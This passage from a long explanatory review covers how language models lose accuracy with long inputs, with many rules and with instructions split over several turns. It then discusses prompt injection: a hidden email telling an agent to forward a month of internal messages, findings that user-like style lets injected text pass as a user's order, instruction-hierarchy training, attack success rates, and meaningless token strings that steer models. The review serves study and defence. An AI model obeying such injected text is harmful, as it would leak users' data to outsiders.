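Liu also measured the share of attention that certain heads gave to the sentence with the right code. Depending on the model, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much filler lowered the log-probability of the right code, while length explained 2% to 8%. The analysis covered 126,473 trials, but its longest texts had only 2,048 tokens, which limited how much effect length could have. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variance in two models, and length explained 2% to 3%.

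The link between attention and the loss may not be causal, because Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the loss changed. Attention also explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in texts with no rival code for the river, where losses were small anyway.

The rival codes also make the question ambiguous. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 7310, the text gives no stated reason to prefer either. A reader who split the probability evenly between them would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had a loss of 1.37. With two rivals, an even split would give 1.10, and the model's loss was 2.24. About half of the loss therefore comes from the ambiguity, and only the rest from the model's failure to weigh the answers evenly.

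#### What would reconcile the results

Liu has a good argument against the test with hidden tokens. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the lookup task by 46 points, but the same filler didn't lower the score when it was visible to the model. Hiding the tokens leaves a large gap in the position numbers, of a kind that doesn't occur in training, so the test is a poor measure of how length affects performance.

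This does not explain away the losses with visible spaces. When Du and colleagues put all the spaces first and the facts next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. But thousands of spaces in a row are unusual text too. On MMLU, Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

Liu accepts that both accounts could be right, since finding a fact may depend mainly on competition while reasoning with it may also suffer from length. The missing experiment would add up to 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text to the reasoning problems and measure the model's attention to the facts as it solves them. If accuracy held up, the unusual filler would explain the earlier losses. If accuracy fell while attention to the facts stayed high, length would be harming the reasoning. If both fell,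 the model would be losing track of facts while reasoning, even though it can recite them when asked. Du and colleagues tested recitation separately, so their results cannot rule this out.

Model size matters here too. The closed models in the same study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, mostly lost much less accuracy with spaces than the open models did, although a Claude model fell by 68 points on MMLU.

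The two accounts imply different remedies. If competing text is the cause, the best remedy is to remove duplicates and outdated versions, and a long but consistent document is fairly safe. If length is the cause, shortening the input should help even when the extra text is harmless. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh, short context. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method removes competing text as well as length, so the result doesn't show which account is right. It also works only if the model can find the facts.

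### Less checking and earlier surrender

Irrelevant text could harm a model's reasoning by shortening it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models in thinking mode on mathematics olympiad problems, presented either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Thinking tokens, alone | Thinking tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
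|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

The largest reduction in the study was 74%, on science questions that followed an unrelated problem in the same conversation. In the two models for which the researchers broke down results by difficulty, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

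The plays did not seem to confuse the models. In the notes that the researchers read, the plays were mentioned briefly, if at all, and dismissed as irrelevant. The models' checking of their answers shrank the most. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that.

One experiment shows that adding irrelevant text before a problem itself makes a model stop reasoning sooner. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning notes and had the model write 64 more, varying only the text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. It also used fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a check. Shorter notes may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because forced extra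 checks also worked less well when the irrelevant text was present.

Agents that search the web show something similar. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four open models on difficult research questions. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before they filled their context windows. GLM-4.7, which can take in about 200,000 tokens, ended 58.2% of its runs on one test this way. Prompting it to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

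These endings became more common both as the context grew and as failed attempts made up more of it. Hard questions also produce long contexts and many failures, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the context causes these endings. But when GLM-4.7 replaced its history with a summary each time the history reached 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on that test rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. The model also made more than twice as many searches and other tool calls, so part of the gain came from extra work. A cleaner context seems to lead to more of this work than an instruction to continue does.

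### How current models cope

Developers now offer models that accept a million tokens, but a model that accepts a long text may not use it well. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included retrieval, reasoning, code, answering questions and learning from examples. The overall score combines results across lengths, and raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered it by 24.3% on average.

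Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and a version of GLM-4.7 without thinking lost the most, 60.5%. The GLM-4.7 figure partly reflects truncation, because the test cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model, so GLM-4.7 never received most of the longest texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score up to a million.

The losses also varied widely within a single model. When the range grew to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, but it still scored 98.0 for learning from examples. A model's advertised limit, or even its average score, is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a particular long document.

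*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and the leading ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall scores. The difference probably comes from the tests. The recall tasks in LEAPS come from older benchmarks, while the retrieval test in ATLAS hides eight related items in each text and its question-answering test surrounds the right passages with distractors. This explanation would fit Liu's argument about competition, though neither benchmark varied competition and length separately.

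LEAPS also tests state tracking, where the model has to work out an answer that the text never states by following a series of changes. In one task, balls lie under cups and the text describes a series of swaps. In another, the model gets code followed by a long series of edits and has to reproduce a few lines of the final version. Each step is easy, but one mistake can make the final answer wrong, so even a tiny error rate matters over a long series.

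Performance on these tasks fell steadily as inputs grew. Across all the LEAPS tasks, some models lost up to 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even the leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins and orders in a market. The researchers had told the models not to use code, so an agent that can write a short program might do much better with the cups. A program helps less with a contract whose later clauses amend earlier ones, because someone must first work out what each clause changes.

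More thinking did not solve the problem. Raising the limit on thinking from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 added little. Some models wrote out every swap and reached the limit before answering. Others settled on a pattern too early. In a task about predicting market movements, GPT-OSS-120B found that the answer matched the last number in two of the examples, treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input.

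## Many instructions at once, or spread over a conversation

A hundred rules about wording and layout fit into a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the inputs in the previous section, but the model has to apply all of them to the same answer. This difficulty differs from that of a long document, where most of the text may be irrelevant and the model has to find the part that matters.

### Length and load

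Coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of standing instructions when a session starts. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the length of this file affects how often an agent obeys one rule in it, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Across 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference. But 500 lines is short by current standards and few rules are this simple, so longer files might still make agents obey less often. The agent's own output seemed to matter more. With each additional function it wrote in a session, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and depended on the task. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis.

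*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested the effects of the number of items and their length separately. Each of 16 models received batches of 2 to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and had to give a total, such as the number of positive reviews. The tests used only items that every model had classified correctly when given that item alone. Success rates fell gradually at first, and at 2,000 items every model was below 20%. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item more than doubled the length of the text but barely changed the results.

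These items are data, not instructions, but each one needs its own piece of work, and small error rates add up. A model that classifies 99.9% of items correctly would get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time. (The test also limited answers to 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item in the largest batches.)

### The arithmetic of keeping every rule

The same calculation applies to rules. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

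| Chance of keeping each rule | Keeps all 10 | Keeps all 40 | Keeps all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% |

To keep all 80 rules even half the time, a model would have to keep each one 99.1% of the time.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules, always present, set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words, so a program could check every rule. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message, which gave 160 essays per model for each number of rules. At 80 rules, only 4 of the 800 essays followed every rule, and at 120 and 160 none did.

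A model's chance of keeping every rule can fall as rules are added, even if it handles each rule just as well. If a model handled 40 rules as well as four separate sets of 10, its chance of keeping all 40 would be its chance of keeping all 10 in one set, raised to the fourth power. For 80 rules, it would be raised to the eighth power.

| Model | 10 rules | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, actual | 80 rules, predicted | 80 rules, actual |
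|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 77% | 23.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 71% | 31.2% | 51% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 52% | 11.9% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 28% | 10.0% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 12% | 9.4% | 1% | 0.6% |

Arithmetic explains nearly all of Qwen 27B's decline but much less of Claude Sonnet 5's. Sonnet's results imply that it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time when there were 10 rules and 96.5% when there were 40. The true drop may be larger, because the five permanent rules, which Eliav considers harder, make up half of the 10-rule list but only an eighth of the 40-rule list.

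Even so, a model can score zero at 80 rules while keeping most of them. If it kept each rule 94% of the time, fewer than one essay in 100 would be perfect. The all-or-nothing score suits rules that nobody may break, such as legal requirements. For house style, the share of rules kept is more informative.

How the rules were presented mattered less than how many there were. None of the four formats was reliably best. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet. Gemini was unusual in often returning a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay when the rules were in prose or a table.

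### Load without meaning

A model given many rules may follow each one less often because it loses track of the list, or because the rules interfere with each other. For example, if an essay has a list of required words, they all have to fit within the same word limit. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an extreme case from earlier work, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when it was given five others as well. It is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the task being harder.

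Kutomanov's own test removes the conflict. The text is a string of unrelated one-syllable nouns, and each rule replaces one noun with another, such as "lake" with "stone". The text has no meaning to interpret, and each rule has one correct result, which a program can check. No replacement word appears in the original text or is itself replaced by another rule, so obeying one rule never changes what another requires. The number of rules can therefore rise from one to 256 without changing the kind of task.

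The test used 2,958 prompts and 642,430 replacements on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Kutomanov estimates that the model can follow 37 to 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needs replacing. If errors were independent, 37 replacements at that rate would all be correct about 15% of the time.

Kutomanov calculated these capacities by estimating how much each extra rule lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement, then adding up these reductions until the predicted success rate fell to 95%, with every other condition at its easiest. No real task with 37 rules offers such conditions, because a short text that contains 37 words to replace has little room for others. The raw results are another reason not to treat the estimates as safe limits. With eight rules, the model made nearly all the replacements correctly when the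 text had 64 different words. When the text had only eight different words, all of which needed replacing, the model got about half right, even though the text was shorter.

The model also lost its place in the text in about a third of the prompts, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. Doubling the length multiplied the odds of this by about 11, but the number of rules made no difference among prompts with the same length and share of words to replace.

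Comparisons with people exist only for a related ability, short-term memory. Kutomanov cites evidence that people can hold about four items in short-term memory, and a study in which GPT-3.5 had a limit similar to people's when judging whether each item in a series matched one a few steps back. Eliav and Kutomanov tested only models. A person with 80 written rules could check them off one by one, so memory span alone would not predict how well people follow them.

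### One small rule, a much shorter answer

Counting how many rules a model follows can miss damage to the rest of its answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked models 40 questions that call for a detailed explanation, then asked them again with a trivial ban, such as one on commas or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but their answers were much shorter. In one example, banning commas cut a Llama model's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

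Another model compared each pair of answers and scored how thoroughly they covered the topic. All seven instruction-tuned models lost between 17% and 48% of their score. The researchers also tested the base versions of three of these models.

| Model | Change in base model | Change in tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |

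The base models had less room to get worse, since their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. But that cannot explain why Qwen's base model did not get worse at all.

The tuned models could usually write a fuller answer under the same ban. When the ban came with the question, Llama's answers were 49% as long as its unrestricted ones. When it answered freely first and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, they were 96% as long. For Qwen, the figures were 13% and 59%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes good answers depend on a few familiar templates, and that banning a common word or punctuation mark forces the model away from them.

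A tuned model might also be inferring more from the ban than the user meant. Someone who forbids openings like "Certainly!" may well want a brief reply, and that ban alone cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113 on average. But a ban on "the" doesn't suggest a wish for brevity, and it did about as much harm as the ban on commas in two of the three main models. Ten human raters confirmed that the answers were missing content, but they did not write any under the same bans, so there is no human baseline.

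### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. To test how models handle this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces each add one fact: that Jay is fighting a sister, how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many are needed, and how fast they melt. GPT-4o proposed the splits and the researchers checked them.

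GPT-4o mini then played the user. It could see every piece but revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rephrasing it. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming, and it could ask questions, discuss the problem or answer. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. This allowed it several attempts, whereas a model given the complete instruction had only one.

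Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could lower scores by itself. To control for this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list, and scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
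|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

All 15 models did worse on every task they attempted when the instruction was split over a conversation. The strongest lost about as much as the weakest, and two models with a thinking mode, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to make performance worse.

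#### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and divided the decline into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score across those runs, roughly what the model scores when a run goes well. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, so the models could often still do the task, but unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

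The division between aptitude and unreliability looks sharper than it is because four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong. If a model solves such a task in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the task in six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. A moderate fall in the success rate therefore appears almost entirely as lost reliability. Even so, a second attempt in a new conversation may well succeed. Setting the temperature to zero barely helped, and GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points.

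#### Why an early guess does lasting harm

The proposed explanation is that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own answers. Suppose a model knows that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and answers "three hours". Then it learns about the melting, which removes 8 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. By now the context contains a complete solution that ignores melting, and the next answer has to continue from a conversation that includes it. (Whether a model should have asked first is a question for the section on incomplete requests.)

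In the noisy-channel model, the mistake is to treat a guess as new evidence about what the user wants. Suppose the first message makes one reading 60% likely, and a later message is three times as probable under the alternative. The probability of that first reading should drop to 33%. But if the reader counts the original 60% judgement three times, once for the message and once for each of two answers based on it, the first reading still looks more likely, at 53%.

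One of the experiments supports this account. After the last piece, the simulated user repeated everything in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 without the reminder and 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. The model had all the information in one message both times, so something in the earlier conversation still lowered its score. The experiment does not show whether the cause was the model's own wrong answers or something else in that conversation. In translation, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse when a document arrived two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely requires changing the translation of an old one.

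Laban and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to the first and last turns, much like the position effects in long documents. They found that longer answers contained more assumptions, too. The models with a thinking mode wrote answers about a third longer than the others, which may be why the extra thinking did not help.

#### Newer models and people

The 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so 39% is not an estimate for current models. Newer tests with different designs show related problems. The agents that Gulati and colleagues tested in 2026 also gained nothing from learning the goal late in a task. McMillan's coding agents followed their rule less often as they wrote more code. *SEQUOR*, a 2026 test that Kutomanov reviews, introduced requirements one after another over 50 turns, and accuracy fell by more than 40%. A model judged those answers and wrongly rejected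 11.5% of correct ones. That error is too small to explain the fall unless it grew with the conversation.

Laban and colleagues compared each model's performance in two conditions but did not test people. People can guess early too, as the Minecraft builders in the section on incomplete requests did, but those builders then corrected their mistakes. A useful human comparison would give people the same split instructions and measure how readily they abandon a first answer when a new fact contradicts it.

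Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to gather everything they have told it into one instruction, then paste that into a new conversation. The strong results with all the pieces in one message suggest this should work, provided the summary adds none of the model's guesses to what the user said.

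## Text written to be mistaken for an instruction

The rules and requests described so far came from people entitled to give them. An assistant that reads email and web pages also reads text from strangers, and a few of them, unlike most writers, benefit from being misread. They use adversarial wording, which is chosen to make the model read the text differently from how its user or operator intends.

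In a jailbreak, a user tries to persuade a model to drop its rules, and the model may give in even when it correctly identifies who is asking. Prompt injection is more directly a failure of reading. The attacker plants text in material the model has to process, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing the model to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but an agent that follows the hidden text also forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to target a particular victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

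### One stream, several writers

A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, whereas a database can receive a command and its data through separate channels. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises a report by the security organisation OWASP, attributes prompt injection to this design, because nothing in the stream reliably separates commands from data.

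Suppose a model treats a passage's role tag and style as two pieces of evidence about who wrote it. The tag marks the passage as web page text, which the model counts as 20 to 1 evidence against the user having written it. The style is that of a user giving an order, which the model counts as 100 to 1 evidence in favour. If the user and the web page were equally likely sources beforehand, the combined odds are 5 to 1 that the user wrote it.

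The arithmetic is correct, but the weights are wrong. Software adds the tags, so a tool tag should settle where a passage came from, whatever the passage sounds like. Models made the same kind of error in the car wash question, where they treated a decisive fact as one consideration among several. Ordinary conversations do little to correct this error, because text with a user's tag nearly always sounds like a user. The 100 to 1 ratio also holds only for honest text. An attacker can choose the style of a passage, so style is worthless as evidence in an attack.

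### The argument from role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* makes a similar case about what happens inside the network:

1. Role tags and writing style activate the same internal feature, which represents who is speaking.
2. When tag and style disagree, style usually outweighs the tag.
3. Outsiders cannot write the tags, but they control the style.
4. The model gives a passage the authority of whichever role it represents the passage as having.

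An outsider can therefore gain a user's authority by sounding like a user.

The evidence for the first two premises comes from probes. The researchers trained them on ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in five different tags in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. Because the words were identical under all five, a probe could only learn the effect of the tag. In real conversations, tag and style go together, so a probe trained on them could have learned either.

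They then tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When they removed all the tags, that probability was 83%, although the probes had learned only from tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" was 2%.

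The same thing happened with 200 real conversations in each of four models. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" at most 20%. In one model, changing the tag lowered the probability of "user" only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

To test the fourth premise, the researchers tried 1,000 times to hijack an agent that was summarising web pages. They kept the harmful command the same and varied only the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least with the model as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. In a separate experiment, a second model rephrased text that imitated a trusted role, keeping the argument but removing the imitation, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as plausible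 ones, at 60% and 63%. The text therefore worked because it seemed to come from a trusted role, not because its argument persuaded the model.

This is good evidence that style affects apparent role and that apparent role affects obedience. The probes can't establish the further claim that role boundaries do not exist inside the model. A probe finds one direction that separates the tags, and style also moves the activations along that direction, but the tag might leave another trace elsewhere that the probe didn't pick up. In a test of ordinary injections, all but one of the models obeyed 2% of them or fewer, so something does stop most of these attacks.

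The paper's explanation is that models have memorised what known attacks look like. Such a model will fail on new attacks and become wary of legitimate requests that resemble known attacks, such as a user's own request to upload a file. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Large collections of attacks can repeat the same attack many times.

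The probes also help explain why a system prompt loses priority as it gets longer. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less it registered as system text, and adding more system tags made no difference. The researchers used the probes on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may represent roles more cleanly.

### Ranking the sources

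The main remedy is to train models to rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, tool, where "system" means the company that provides the model. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible response and goes down the list of roles. At each role, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions.

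OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a harmless example. A developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. No response can satisfy both, so the model follows the developer's rule and offers the first step, the factors (x + 1)(x + 1). If the student had asked for help in Spanish, the model would have followed both instructions.

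Read literally, the procedure would let through an instruction in a web page or email that conflicts with nothing ranked above it. A user who asks for a summary of an inbox has probably said nothing about forwarding messages, so the model could follow an email that tells it to forward them. The model also has to recognise that web pages and emails have no authority to give it instructions. OpenAI does say that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but to apply that rule, or any ranking of sources, a model has to identify correctly which text is tool output.

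A model being trained to follow the ranking of messages may fail a hard task for reasons unrelated to the ranking, and a model used to grade its answers may make mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short program could check. A second model wrote the conflicting low-ranked messages, tested them on the model in training and revised them, so the attacks became harder to resist as the defence improved.

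A model can also score well by refusing everything. To prevent this, some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. Without those tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

| | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
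| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The gains carried over to kinds of conflict absent from the training, which is hard to explain by memorised attacks alone. But the perfect score was on a fixed set of attacks, and the 127 human attackers, who could revise their attempts and earned a bounty for success, still succeeded on more than one task in ten. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout its training.

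Another remedy would mark every token with its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two versions. One adds to each token a learned signal for the rank of its source, and the other rotates the internal vectors of tokens that are data. An attacker can't forge either mark through wording, but the model still has to learn to rely on the mark over the style of the text. The probes from the role confusion study could test whether it does.

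### How well the training holds

One objection to the argument from role confusion is that the best models now resist nearly all attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate about eighteenfold, to 0.21%. The model scored 99.99% on tests of the ranking itself, where the user tries to override the developer or the system. OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for these tests, so the figures may overstate its resistance. Even at a failure rate of 0.21%, about two in every thousand attacks hidden in third-party content would succeed.

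Anthropic's results come from several September 2026 tests, all run without the company's dedicated injection safeguards. For the first two rows, the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks that had worked well on a range of models.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, success on one try | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, success within 15 tries | 1.0% | 4.8% |
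| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Coding, trained attacker | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.9% | 90.9% |

On the fixed attacks, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. About ten months earlier, the leading models were far more vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's failure rate on an earlier Gray Swan test as 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rate within 100 would have been 99%, so the chance of success must have varied widely between attacks or targets.

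The results in the last row of the table are less alarming than they look, because the test unusually favoured the attacker, which trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that it then attacked and had 200 tries at each. The Fable figure reflects failures by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Safety filters passed about 64% of Fable's requests to that model, and every successful attack was on a request that it answered. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the filters did not pass requests on at random, so those requests may have contained weaker attacks. In the Opus 5 results, the successful attacks were against Opus 5 itself.

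A score of zero on a fixed test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next test. In July, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. In September, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 new scenarios. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 tries on the Gray Swan attacks also rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The conditions were not identical, and with all of Anthropic's safeguards on, no browsing attack succeeded in September either. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give false confidence.

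Training has made successful attacks much rarer, and an attacker who cannot practise on the target will usually fail. Models may still confuse roles, however, because a model can represent a stranger's sentence as a user's and still refuse it because it looks suspicious. Outsiders can't check whether the newest models identify the source correctly, because they lack the access needed to run the probes.

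### Prompts that mean nothing to people

An injected command is at least readable, so a person who found it in the email would know what it was for. Some text steers models without making sense to a human reader. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary requests, collected a model's responses to each, and searched for other strings of tokens that would make the same responses probable. They measured the distance between the original and a substitute as

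distance = average of [ln P(response | original) − ln P(response | substitute)]

The average is over responses to the original prompt, and a distance of zero means the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution. For comparison, GPT-4 generated a guess at the prompt from the responses.

One original was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a distance of 19.4 from the original. The search produced a jumble of word fragments at a distance of 3.7. A typical response was about 40 times less probable after the jumble than after the original, and more than 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's fluent guess. These ratios are so large because they compare probabilities of whole responses, where small differences at each token multiply. The best search method got closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did for about 92% of the requests.

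Many of the strings also worked on models that had played no part in the search, so the effect is not a quirk of one network. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gemini Pro answered 75 of the 100 strings faithfully, GPT-4 answered 62 and Claude 3 Haiku answered 36.

At least some of these prompts, though, seem to carry the original message in a form that no person would write and few could read. The one about soil contains "aerate soil" intact, followed a little later by the Hungarian word for "two" and then "ways", so a reader who knew enough languages could work it out. GPT-4's guess left out the "two". The odd fragments do matter, because replacing tokens at random damaged these prompts more than it damaged the originals.

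Readable prompts unrelated to the task are harder to explain this way. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, had a model write system prompts about a persona, a tone or a ritual, and rejected any that used words connected with the test questions. They tried the prompts on sample questions, had the model vary the best ones over three rounds, and kept the best one. The figures are average accuracy over seven tests.

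| Model | Irrelevant prompt | Prompt optimised for the task | "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.8% |

On the larger model, a single irrelevant prompt used for all seven tests did as well as a separate prompt for each test. Other prompts found in the same way pushed models towards even numbers, prime numbers, wrong answers or the first answer option, usually more strongly than a direct order such as "Always pick an even number".

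Some of this has an ordinary explanation. The irrelevant prompts also told the model to answer the question directly, and with "think step by step" the larger model got only 83% on school mathematics, a poor score for a model of its kind. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier to score. The steering prompts also contained hints. The researchers asked for themes of coming first when they wanted prompts that favoured the first option, and for themes of misdirection when they wanted wrong answers. A model that picks up such a theme is responding to the prompt's content, though too strongly.

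Even with those deductions, a model doesn't read exactly as a person does. Training leads it to read the kind of text people write much as they do, because a model that read such text very differently would predict it badly. But training does little to constrain how a model reads jumbled fragments that nobody writes, or how much a persona affects its answer to an arithmetic problem. A search can find text that models and people read differently, so a person who checks a document for hidden commands may approve it even though it would still change what a model does.

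### Forged letters

People usually learn who is speaking from outside the text, for example by recognising a voice or seeing who hands them a note. Someone who reads aloud a letter containing an order doesn't suppose that the order comes from the person who asked to hear it. A model has tags to identify the speaker, but they are in the same text as the words they label, and the probes suggest that the model can give the words more weight than the tags.

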